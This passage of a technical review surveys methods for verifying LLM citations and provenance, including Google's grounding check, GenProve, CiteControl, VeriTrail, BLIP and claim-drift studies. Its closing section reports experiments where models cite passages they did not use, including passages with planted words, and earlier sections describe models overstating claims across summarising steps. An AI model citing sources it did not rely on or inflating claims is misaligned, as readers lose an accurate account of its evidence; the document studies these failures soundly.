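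That comparison makes the new method look a little better than it is. The annotators rated redundancy and credibility as well as support, and an entailment model can't measure the first two. Much of the gain may also come from using a better model, since an older recall score that uses GPT-4o reached 0.61. Combining everything in one rating also means that a reader can't tell whether a low rating reflects a passage that fails to support the claim or just a weak source. But the objection about sentences that need no citation seems right, and a checker can address it by excluding them before it calculates a score.

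### Google's grounding check

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial checker that excludes sentences needing no check, such as "Here is what I found". A developer sends it an answer and up to 200 reference texts, which Google calls "facts" although the service doesn't check whether they are true. In under half a second, the service returns citations for the answer's claims and a support score from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the fraction of claims that the texts support.

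The service treats each sentence as one claim, and the texts must support all of it. Google's example is the claim that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975. The whole claim counts as ungrounded because the date is wrong, although the names are right. In another example, an answer says that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, then adds, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The second sentence gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film, and the answer scores 0.54.

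This strict rule is sensible for a filter, because a reader who trusts the sentence will also trust its wrong detail. But it makes the score depend on how the answer divides its claims into sentences. If the answer had put the director and both actors in one sentence, it would have contained no supported claims instead of one out of two. The overall score can also be high despite a serious error. An answer with nine supported sentences and one that gives a wrong dose would score 0.9 if the score exactly matched the fraction of supported sentences. Developers can request a score for each sentence, and should do so for medical answers.

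A high score doesn't guarantee that each citation is right, either. In one of Google's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites a text that mentions only the ship's sinking in 1912. Another of the supplied texts gives the 1997 release date, so the answer's score of 0.99 is justified, but a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find that date. The mismatch may just be a mistake in the documentation.

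Developers can set a threshold for citations, which is 0.6 by default. Raising it gives fewer but stronger citations. The threshold doesn't measure what share of the citations are correct, so 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of them are.

### How many unsupported claims get through

The share of unsupported claims that pass a filter depends on how many there were to begin with. Let $b$ be the share of claims that are unsupported, $m$ the share of those that the checker misses, and $f$ the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. If the system removes every flagged claim, the unsupported share of what remains is

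$$\frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

The numbers below are invented. Each row starts with 1,000 claims, and the checker wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| Unsupported at the start | Share the checker misses | Unsupported among those that pass | Share the checker flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 17% |
| 40% | 20% | 80 of 620 (12.9%) | 38% |
| 40% | 50% | 200 of 740 (27.0%) | 26% |

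In the first row, the filter cuts the unsupported share of claims from 10% to 2.4%. If each answer contains ten of the remaining claims and the errors are independent, about 22% of answers still include at least one unsupported claim. The filter also removes 90 supported claims in order to catch 80 unsupported ones. The third row shows what could happen if most failures were partial and therefore harder to detect.

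The last column matters when reading these studies because a researcher who reported the share of flagged claims as the unsupported rate would give 17% when the true rate was 10%, or 26% when it was 40%.

The published figures in *GANDR* imply that annotators questioned about 11 of the 35 legal claims that its checking tool had passed as supported. The sample is small, but that is a high rate for claims that a lawyer might not check again. The tool's 88% detection rate comes from a sample with equal numbers of each of its four labels. If the tool passed most claims in normal use, it would detect a smaller share of the bad ones.

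Adding a second checker helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each missed 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones, and their errors were independent, only 4% of unsupported claims would pass both, but 19% of supported claims would be flagged by at least one. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more than with people, so a second LLM judge would probably miss many of the same unsupported claims as the first.

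## GenProve: insights condensed or inferred from passages

An automated checker compares a claim with a passage, but some claims are supported only by several passages together. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 to expand into healthcare. One text mentions the first acquisition, another mentions the second, and a third describes the company's acquisitions that year as a move into healthcare.

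Much of what people want from documents is insight that condenses several sentences or follows only from passages taken together, so a search for its exact words will usually fail. LangExtract can store such conclusions only as attributes, which aren't linked to the source text. A system can list all the passages involved, but no quotation shows how they combine, so the reader still has to work that out.

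### Labels for how a sentence uses its source

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to label that step. After each sentence of its answer, the model writes one or more triples, each made up of a document number, a sentence number and a relation. There are three relations:

- **Quotation:** the answer copies some or all of the source's wording, perhaps with a change of tense or word order.
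- **Compression:** the answer condenses longer material. For example, "The dam releases water because of heavy rain" can stand for a longer account of continuous rain, rising water and a forced discharge.
- **Inference:** the answer states a conclusion that the source implies but doesn't state.

A sentence can have several triples. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about the television series *Bunk'd* takes the renewal date from one source sentence and the premiere date from another, and both count as quotations.

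Because the model identifies source sentences only by number, software can look up each one and show it unaltered. But the model assigns the "quotation" label itself, and the label allows small changes, so an answer labelled this way may not be verbatim.

The labels could save readers time, since an inference deserves a closer look than a quotation. But the definition of inference is loose. The experts who checked the training data accepted commonsense conclusions that "extend but do not contradict" the evidence. Suppose a patient's notes list metformin and the model concludes that she has diabetes. That extends the notes without contradicting them, but it would fail the "according to" test because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions.

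### The ReFInE dataset and the two training stages

ReFInE, the dataset behind GenProve, has 22,634 examples, each with a question, several documents and a long answer. Wei and colleagues took the examples from a public collection and had GPT-4o propose triples for every answer sentence. Three annotators removed unusable or badly formatted examples. Three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and that the relation was correct. The average answer has 94 words and 7.6 triples, and most triples are quotations.

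In the first training stage, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, learned to reproduce 12,540 of these answers with their triples. In the second, it wrote several answers to each of 5,256 other questions. A program scored the answers, and training made the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The researchers kept the remaining 4,838 examples for testing.

The score, or reward, has two parts:

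$$R = \alpha R_{\text{sim}} + \beta R_{\text{prov}}$$

$R_{\text{sim}}$ measures how closely each sentence follows the wording of the most similar sentence in the reference answer. $R_{\text{prov}}$ is the F1 score for the triples, averaged over the reference sentences. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them.

Suppose the reference cites sentence 6 of document 1 as a quotation and sentence 3 of document 2 as an inference. The model cites the same two sentences but labels both as quotations. Only one triple of document, sentence and label matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The score would be the same if the model had replaced sentence 3 with an irrelevant sentence, or with a different one that supported the claim equally well, because the program only compares triples with the reference and doesn't check whether the cited sentences support the claim.

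Most of the improvement in the triples came from the first stage, which raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 32.5 to 50.5. The second stage raised it only to 51.2 but did more for the answers as a whole, raising an LLM judge's overall rating from 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5. When the researchers removed $R_{\text{sim}}$, F1 rose to 60.3, but the wording moved much further from the reference answers and the judge's rating fell to 2.7. Rewarding a model only for matching the expected citations could therefore improve its links while making its answers worse.

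### Results by relation

Wei and colleagues compared GenProve with fourteen other models. Three human experts rated each model's answers to 200 questions from 0 to 5, scoring the text separately from the triples. The medians below are calculated from their published ratings:

| | Answer text | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.29 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| Best of the fourteen | 4.36 | 3.95 | 2.33 | 1.26 |
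| Median of the fourteen | 3.99 | 3.17 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 4.24 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

GenProve scored highest on all three relations, but its score for inference was still poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the best answers and was the best of the fourteen at linking quotations, but scored close to zero for inference.

These scores probably exaggerate how badly the other models find evidence. If the reference has an inference and the model uses no inference label, the model gets 0 for that relation, even if it cited the right sentences and labeled them compressions. GenProve had learned from thousands of examples how the dataset distinguishes inference from compression. The other models had only a prompt, and its worked example contains no inferences. Several of those models are also old by now.

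GenProve's F1 rose from 51.2 for exact triples to 92.4 when Wei and colleagues ignored sentence numbers and relations and scored only the choice of document. So it usually finds the right document, and most of its errors are in choosing the sentence or the relation. Wei and colleagues also warn that correct triples don't make an answer accurate or complete, since the model may have left out opposing evidence.

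### Citation failure: a correct answer with missing evidence

An inference from several passages can be correct even when its citations are incomplete. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) call this "citation failure" and distinguish it from "response failure", where the answer itself is unsupported.

In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 names Kinshasa as the capital, and document 4 reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The possible results include:

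| Answer | Cites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2004 | 2 and 4 | Success |
| 28 March 2004 | 3 and 4 | Citation failure |
| 1960 | Any document | Response failure |

In the second row, a reader who knows that Kinshasa is the capital doesn't need document 2. But if the missing link were that a patient's drug belongs to a class that a guideline warns against, the reader might not know it. The aspirin advice from claude-opus-5 failed in a similar way, because the quotation left out the guideline's mention of 12 weeks.

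Buchmann and Gurevych built a test called CiteControl to measure citation failure. It uses four sets of questions with known answers and evidence, so it doesn't need an LLM judge. Each question comes with about 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. The main score is the average share of the necessary documents that a model cited, measured only on questions it answered correctly. Extra citations don't raise the score because only the first few count.

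| Model | One document states the answer | One document, yes/no answer | Chain of two to four documents | News events: chains and time spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

All but the smallest models cited almost perfectly when an answer relied on a single document, but all eighteen left out some evidence when it relied on a chain of documents. GPT-5.2 had the best score, 87.0, and newer models probably do better. This score is the percentage of necessary documents cited, so the share of answers with incomplete citations could be higher than 13%. If every incomplete answer lacked one of two necessary documents, 26% of GPT-5.2's correct answers would have incomplete citations.

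Models cited the last document in a chain, which contains the answer, more often than the earlier ones. In the Kinshasa example, they would tend to cite the report of the coup and omit the document about the capital. They also tended to cite too few documents.

Most models cited the right document on the yes/no questions, even though no document there contains the answer as such. This is evidence against the explanation that models cite only documents containing the words of the answer. Models also did better on questions about the time between two events, where neither document states the answer, than on chains of news events. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document does contain the answer, models are less likely to cite the others.

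They reduced the failures by combining three signals in a system called Citention:

- the citations the model wrote
- the model's attention to each document, meaning how heavily it weighted that document's words while writing
- the results of a separate search for documents similar to the question and answer

Attention helped most in finding the document that contained the answer. Search helped most with the earlier links, because the question often shares words with them. In the coup example, the word "capital" appears in the question but not in the answer. Combining the two methods improved citation scores over the model's own citations by at least 5% on average for each of the six open-weight models tested. Using the attention signal requires access to the model's internals. The researchers also set the number of documents to cite for each dataset and question. A real system would have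 to guess that number, so it would probably gain less.

### Facts derived from other facts

A research agent may take many steps to reach a conclusion, and each step can lose the link to the source. One way to preserve it is to store every fact with an address and every derived fact with a list of the facts behind it. Chin (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models*, describes a design that stores each fact with the address and title of a web page, a time and a confidence score. A derived fact also has a written reason. If the system derives $f_3$ from $f_1$ and $f_2$ with reasoning strength $r$, then

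$$\text{conf}(f_3) = r \cdot \min(\text{conf}(f_1), \text{conf}(f_2)).$$

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and a strength of 0.9, the derived fact gets a confidence of 0.72. This is probably too high. If the conclusion needs both facts and their errors are independent, the chance that both are true is only 0.72, and multiplying by the strength of 0.9 gives about 0.65. The address also points to a whole page, so a reader checking the first fact has to find the relevant sentence.

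*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to data analysis, where the evidence is often a calculation. Software records which tables and variables went into each result. The model then uses a "bind" command to attach a claim to a calculated value, and an "infer" command to derive a new claim from earlier ones with a stated reason. A reader can therefore trace a claim such as "Q3 revenue grew 12.3% year-over-year" back through the calculation to the raw tables.

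The software rejects a "bind" to a value that doesn't exist, but it doesn't check how the model describes the value. The model could mislabel the 12.3% as profit growth and the link would still work. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the check enforces "provenance, not semantic truth". In their tests, 87.6% of the claims in VeriGraph's answers were supported by the evidence it exposed, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.4 working as an ordinary data agent.

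### Tracing a claim through intermediate summaries

Other systems summarize documents, then summarize the summaries. GraphRAG, a Microsoft method for answering questions about large collections, has a model extract people, things and relationships from chunks of text. The model then writes reports on groups of related items, drafts partial answers from those reports, and combines the partial answers into a final one. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test on 1,479 news articles, each answer drew on about 114,000 pieces of text, too many for anyone to read to find where an error began.

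VeriTrail, a tracing method, works backwards from the final answer. It splits the answer into claims and, for each one, collects the texts the model was given when it wrote the answer. Software numbers the sentences in those texts. A model picks the numbers of the relevant sentences, and software discards any number that doesn't exist. A model then decides whether the evidence supports the whole claim. If it does, VeriTrail moves back to the texts behind the chosen sentences and repeats the process until it reaches the original documents. If it doesn't, VeriTrail checks the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case it missed something, and stops after a set number of failures in a row.

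Requiring more failures before flagging a claim made VeriTrail's flags more accurate, but it caught fewer unsupported claims. When one failure was enough, it caught 87% of the unsupported claims in book summaries and 90% in the news answers, but only 44% and 55% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. When three failures were required, 76% and 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 71% and 56% of the unsupported claims. It missed some because it ignored part of the claim. For example, it accepted that "NATO and its member states" had supplied weapons to Ukraine on evidence that covered only the member states.

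Human annotators found that 14% of the claims in the book summaries and 26% of those in the news answers lacked full support. The models that wrote them are old, but where the errors arose is still informative. Of the errors it correctly caught, VeriTrail attributed 32% in the book summaries to the final summary and 22% in the news answers to the final answer. It attributed the rest to earlier steps, which means that an intermediate text already supported the false claim. A checker that compared the final text only with the texts it was written from would probably have missed most of these errors.

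### How small overstatements add up

Microsoft's *VeriTrail* post, which introduces the method, includes a good example of a claim becoming broader and more certain between steps. An intermediate report stated that problems with disposing of and repairing electric-car batteries influence China's electric-car market. A partial answer then stated that such problems "may also contribute to the sluggishness in retail auto sales", which turned an influence into a possible cause of slow sales and extended the claim from electric cars to cars in general. The final answer dropped the "may" and stated that battery repair problems do contribute to slow car sales in China.

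VeriTrail rejected the claim and traced the error to the final answer because no earlier text supported the whole claim. That is reasonable, but fixing only the last step would leave the overstatement in the partial answer.

Even Microsoft's example of a fully supported claim was broader than its source. The original article quoted someone describing a North Carolina bill to cap the price of insulin. The final claim was that there had been "legislative efforts" in the US to address the cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail accepted the claim at every stage because one state's bill is a legislative effort in the US, but a reader could still think it referred to national laws covering test strips and pumps.

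Checking each step against the one before doesn't prevent this, because each check allows a little uncertainty. Suppose a checker accepts any step that is 90% likely to be true given the previous one. After four steps that must all hold, the conclusion may be only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, likely given the source, so the source doesn't support it even though every step passed.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how claims change over five steps. They started with claims that Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted, and asked each model in a chain for a "concise verified summary" of the previous model's text, without giving it any means of verification. In one condition the models received only the text. In the other they also received a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.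 The table shows the share of factual statements in the output that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supported:

| | After step 1 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout, text only | 20.7% | 31.1% |
| Same model throughout, with record | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Five different models, text only | 6.0% | 59.0% |
| Five different models, with record | 0% | 2.9% |

The difference is very large, but the record may not explain all of it. The models that received it also had to return the claim in a fixed format, which may have encouraged them to copy the claim unchanged. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of their method separately. They used small models with four to eight billion parameters, and in the mixed chain most of the growth came at the fourth and fifth steps, when Mistral 7B and Granite 8B took over. Larger models might add less. *LLM as a Broken Telephone*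 (2025) also found more distortion in longer chains, which restrictive prompts and less random output reduced.

When one model handled all five steps, it reproduced the record correctly in 84% to 94% of outputs at each step. If errors at different steps were independent, only about 60% of claims would have kept a complete record throughout. Software could copy the record forward instead of having a model retype it, as deterministic quoting does with quotations. But an intact record could then be attached to a claim that had changed, so someone would still have to compare the final claim with the original passage.

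## BLIP: finding a passage that reproduces the answer

Comparing a claim with its source takes a long time when the source is a 35-page police file and nobody knows which page matters. Journalists in California face this task with records of police misconduct and serious uses of force, which a 2018 state law opened to the public. A coalition of newsrooms, universities and legal groups began requesting the records. The resulting database contains 1.5 million pages on about 12,000 cases, according to Stanford's *New database makes once-secret police records accessible to the public* (2025).

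The coalition used language models to extract details such as dates and officers' names. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that worked on the database, explains that the team tested the models against hand-labeled samples and cared more about avoiding wrong entries than about finding every right one. These tests measure how often a model is right overall, but they can't show whether it named the right officer in a particular file.

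*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a system meant to help people check single answers. In the paper's example, a journalist wants the names of the officers who used force, and gpt-4o-mini reads a 35-page file and answers "Officer Anderson, Maya" (not the real name). Journalists often read the whole file to check such an answer. An engineer on the project wrote a keyword search for words like "Officer" and "Captain", which cut reviewing time by a factor of seven but produced many false hits and missed relevant passages. BLIP instead searches for a short part of the file from which the same model gives the same answer.

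### Verifiable and minimal provenance

Let $T$ be a text made of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, let $Q$ be a question, and let $A = L(T, Q)$ be the answer that model $L$ gives after reading the whole text. Let $P$ be some of the sentences of $T$, in their original order. The function $I$ compares two answers and returns True if they are identical or mean the same, as "2012" and "year 2012" do. Then $P$ is *verifiable provenance* for the answer if

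$$I(L(P, Q), A) = \text{True}.$$

In words, the same model, asked the same question about $P$ alone, gives an equivalent answer. The whole text always passes this test, so Lin and colleagues also want the passage to be *minimal*, which means that removing any one sentence changes the answer:

$$I(L(P \setminus \{s\}, Q), A) = \text{False} \quad \text{for every sentence } s \text{ in } P.$$

Here is an invented file with five sentences:

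1. Officer Lee reached the store first and spoke to the manager.
2. Officer Anderson arrived two minutes later.
3. She struck the man twice with a baton.
4. An ambulance took him to the hospital.
5. The department closed the case in March.

The question is which officer used force. A model might give these answers:

| Sentences the model receives | Answer | Equivalent to the full answer? |
|---|---|---|
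| 1 to 5 | Officer Anderson | (full text) |
| 1, 2, 3 | Officer Anderson | Yes |
| 2, 3 | Officer Anderson | Yes |
| 1, 3 | Officer Lee | No |
| 3 | The text doesn't name the officer | No |
| 2 | The text doesn't mention any force | No |

Sentences 1 to 3 are verifiable provenance but not minimal, because sentence 1 can go. Sentences 2 and 3 are minimal.

### How the search works

A text of $n$ sentences has $2^n$ subsets. Five sentences have only 32, but a real document has too many for software to try them all. Removing one sentence at a time from the full text is possible but slow. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, Lin and colleagues found that this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question.

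BLIP first prunes the text and then refines what remains. To prune, it ranks parts of the text by their similarity to the question and answer, then adds them one at a time until the model gives the original answer again. Suppose it ranks the five sentences in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. It gives the model sentence 2, then sentences 1 and 2, then sentences 1 to 3, and stops because the model answers "Officer Anderson".

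In the refinement phase, software tries deleting each remaining sentence, starting from the end. Without sentence 3 there is no force, so it stays. Without sentence 2 the answer changes to Lee, so that stays too. Without sentence 1 the answer is still Anderson, so the software deletes it. It then tries sentences 2 and 3 again, because deleting sentence 1 could have made one of them unnecessary. Both are still needed, and the search ends after eight calls to the model.

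With longer texts, BLIP ranks 20 equal blocks instead of single sentences. Adding blocks one at a time is cheap if the evidence ranks near the top, but the model has to reread the earlier blocks on each attempt. If it needs the top $k$ blocks, it reads

$$1 + 2 + \dots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

blocks in total, which is 6 for three blocks but 120 for fifteen. The recommended version therefore switches to a binary search after about eight blocks. This repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points in the ranking and takes at most five calls. When more than about ten sentences are left to refine, BLIP also deletes them in batches of one, two, four and so on, going back to one whenever the answer changes. Working from the end saves money too, because successive prompts then start with the same text, and model providers charge less for text that the model has just processed.

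### The monotonicity assumption

The search always ends with a minimal passage, but that passage may contain a shorter one that also reproduces the answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a four-sentence text where only three passages reproduce the answer: sentence 1, sentences 1 to 3, and the full text. BLIP gets down to sentences 1 to 3, finds that it can't remove any one of them, and stops without trying sentence 1 alone.

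This can't happen if the task is *strongly monotonic*, which means that if a passage reproduces the answer, adding more sentences from the text never changes that. Models come fairly close to this. In tests with three models on three datasets, 81% to 98% of randomly enlarged passages still gave the same answer, depending on the model and dataset.

Lin and colleagues also define a looser condition, *weak monotonicity*, which requires that any working passage can be expanded to the full text one sentence at a time, in some order, without the answer changing. Between 96% and 100% of the tasks they tested met this condition. They present a proof that, under this condition, a minimal passage cannot contain a shorter working one. But the proof wrongly assumes that the path from the shorter passage to the full text passes through the minimal one. Suppose that only the sentence sets {1}, {1, 4},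 {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text of four sentences work. Each can be expanded to the full text one sentence at a time. Yet {1, 2, 3} is minimal, because none of the pairs inside it works, and it still contains {1}. The error matters little in practice, since a reader might get a few unnecessary sentences but the passage would still reproduce the answer.

### Passages that models name themselves

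A much simpler method is to ask the model which sentences its answer came from. Lin and colleagues tried this on five datasets, with 500 pairs of questions and documents from each. They gave a model the question, the answer and the numbered sentences of the document, and asked for the numbers of the sentences that had contributed to the answer. They then checked whether those sentences alone reproduced it. The table gives the share that did, along with the length and cost of BLIP's passages for answers by gpt-4o-mini:

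| Dataset | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o | gemini-2-flash | BLIP: share of text | BLIP: cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 62% | 65% | 41% | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 68% | 77% | 37% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia, mostly multi-step) | 65% | 79% | 61% | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| CUAD (legal contracts) | 59% | 71% | 55% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 71% | 76% | 68% | 11.3% | 1.2 |
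| Average | 65% | 74% | 53% | | |

The cost is a multiple of the cost of answering the question from the full text.

Lin and colleagues write that roughly half of the passages named by models fail the test, but by their own averages it is a little over a third. The models are old, and current ones would probably do better. A failure also doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence was bad. A model asked about Amazon may not be able to answer from "we employed 29,239 people" in a financial report, but a person who knows the report is Amazon's can.

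BLIP's passages reproduced the answer in 100% of cases by design, because the software accepts a passage only if it reproduces the answer, and can fall back on the full text if nothing shorter does. BLIP's main achievement is finding short passages at a modest cost. On Qasper, it cut documents of about 9,000 tokens to passages of about 300. The search costs 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question, so an answer with a passage costs a little over twice as much as an answer without one. The search takes 4 to 10 seconds, not counting the time to rank the blocks.

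A test by Lin and colleagues gives better evidence that these passages contain what a person would want to see. It used 200 questions about large tables of films and restaurants, where the rows holding the answer were already known. BLIP's passages always included those rows, and contained nothing else for 96% to 100% of the questions, depending on the set. When gpt-4o named the rows itself, it chose exactly the right ones for 62% to 79% of the questions. These questions suit BLIP well, though, because each table row is a self-contained fact.

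Eight people also rated passages from four documents. They gave BLIP's passages an average of 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search. They said BLIP's passages had the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search results. BLIP's lowest usefulness score, 4.1, was for the police report. One passage read "Use of force details. Involved officer: reporting officer – John Smith" (again a changed name), and readers were unsure whether Smith had used force. The study did not measure whether the passages helped people catch wrong answers.

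### When the reproduced answer is wrong

BLIP guarantees only that the model will repeat its answer when given the passage. Suppose that Smith merely wrote the report. If the model misreads the line about Smith in the full file, it will probably misread it in the short passage too, and BLIP will accept the passage. The passage can still help a journalist, who is more likely to notice the ambiguity in one line than in 35 pages.

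The outcome is worse if the model overlooks evidence against its answer, because BLIP removes everything that doesn't affect the answer, including that evidence. For example, the invented file could have a sixth sentence: "A later review found that the report had confused the two officers." If the model ignores this sentence, it answers "Officer Anderson" with or without it, so BLIP deletes it. The journalist then sees two sentences that clearly support the wrong name.

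BLIP can return up to five different minimal passages, which raises the cost of the search from about 1.3 to 1.8 times the cost of answering the question. The extra passages help when one gives the right answer by coincidence. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a scientific paper came out, and one of the passages is an entry in its reference list for a different paper from the same year. A reader can reject that entry and ask for another passage. But every additional passage has to reproduce the original answer, so the correction in the sixth sentence wouldn't appear in any of them.

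Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a passage can lead the model to an answer without leading a person to it. They call provenance "true" if it would lead a person to the same answer, and they exclude two cases where no such passage exists: ambiguous questions, such as one about Amazon's revenue that doesn't give a period, and wrong answers. Excluding wrong answers simplifies the definition but makes the guarantee less useful to a journalist, who needs the passage because the answer might be wrong.

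They also limit the kinds of question BLIP suits. It works for questions that find, combine or list facts, and for simple counts. It doesn't suit averages, because a passage containing only the number 3 would reproduce the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Negation is also a problem. If someone asks whether any officer used a Taser and the answer is no, almost any page that doesn't mention a Taser will reproduce that answer. This could affect the published results, since yes/no questions make up 71% of the CUAD sample and 41% of the PubMedQA sample, and Lin and colleagues don't report the negative answers separately.

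Earlier research showed that a model can reproduce an answer from text that no person would accept as support for it. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did", and the model still gave the right answer, with more confidence than before. Their models were much weaker than today's, and they shortened the questions rather than the sources. BLIP deletes whole sentences, so its passages at least remain readable.

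### The equivalence judge and repeated runs

Unless the developer requires an exact match, a language model decides whether two answers are equivalent. Lin and colleagues tested five models as judges on 2,000 pairs of short texts and found accuracies from 90% to 97%. In *MemFlow* (2026), a study of memory systems for small models, GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched human labels on 89.6% of answers, and the disagreements were mostly borderline cases.

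A small error rate can add up during a search, because the judge evaluates every attempted deletion. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of changed answers and the search attempts 20 deletions that should fail. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The real risk is probably lower, since most changed answers are obviously different. But the judge might accept "Officer Anderson" in place of "Officers Anderson and Lee", and the passage would then omit the evidence about Lee. Requiring an exact match is safer for names and dates, although BLIP may then keep some sentences it could have removed.

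The guarantee also assumes that the model gives the same answer when asked again. Lin and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable next token and ran each pair of question and text 50 times. The most common answer accounted for 93% to 99% of runs by exact wording, and 97% to 99.8% when a judge grouped equivalent answers. Random variation was therefore a minor problem for these models. A different model, or an updated version, could still give a different answer from the same passage.

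### Answers from memory

The definition allows the passage to be empty. If a model can name Germany's capital without reading anything, an empty passage counts as verifiable provenance for that answer. Lin and colleagues don't cover this case in their limits on eligible questions, and they report no test with an empty passage.

It could happen often with questions drawn from Wikipedia, which models can often answer from general knowledge. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), gpt-5-mini answered 67% of HotpotQA questions correctly when asked for its best guess without any documents. Lin and colleagues also used HotpotQA, but they don't publish the prompt they gave their models, so it is unclear whether they instructed the models to use only the text. BLIP's passages for that dataset averaged about 100 tokens, which suggests that the model usually needed some text, though a fair number of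 passages could still have been empty.

An empty passage is easy for a reader to notice, but it is harder to notice when the model needs a clue from the text and supplies the rest from memory. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions when the supplied text was insufficient. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text listed actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to know the role already. If a source did state the role, BLIP could delete that sentence without changing the answer, and the reader would get a passage that names the actress but doesn't support the claim about her. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found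 a related weakness in methods that score passages by removing them. The methods ranked passages differently after a model had trained on the same content.

A developer could catch the simplest cases by asking the model the question once without any text. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for memory in AI agents, used a similar check. It tested three models on its 1,604 questions without documents and dropped the 190 (11.8%) that at least two answered correctly. For BLIP, the check would need only one short prompt per question, but it wouldn't detect when a model can give only part of the answer without the text.

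Memory is probably less of a problem with the police files, since they were secret until recently and gpt-4o-mini is unlikely to have seen them in training. But even there, a passage can reproduce the answer without being the one the model used. If an incident report, an internal investigation and a court record all name Officer Anderson, BLIP may return a passage from the incident report even though the model took the name from the court record.

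## Experiments on whether models use the passages they cite

A model may not have used the passage that BLIP finds, or the passages that the model itself cites. Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization, where a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that happens to agree. They gave a model the chance to cite passages that it had no good reason to cite.

### Planting words in other passages

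One experiment tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, on 1,444 real user questions. The model received five Wikipedia passages for each question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, citing two passages. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage too.

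| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Planted passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant passage that the model hadn't cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage cited for something else in the answer | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations is the share of planted passages that the model cited when they were relevant even before words were added to them. It isn't an estimate of how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The rate may be higher for relevant passages because the added words turn some of them into something close to evidence. For example, a passage about the cast of *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" is a much more plausible source than Nixon's speech.

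Wallat and colleagues checked whether the planted passages contained the claim by giving the model each passage alone. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, so most of the planted passages probably didn't contain the claim. But when given a passage it had originally cited, the model produced the phrase in only about 30% to 40% of cases, so the check is rather noisy.

The experiment shows that a model can cite a passage because of matching words. But Command-R+ still cited its two original passages about *Rocky* and may well have taken the answer from one of them, so the experiment can't show where the answer came from.

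Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the original one. They also added a control that measured how often the model cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. When they planted four words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved there for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and for 2.9% on one based on web text. The control rate was zero.

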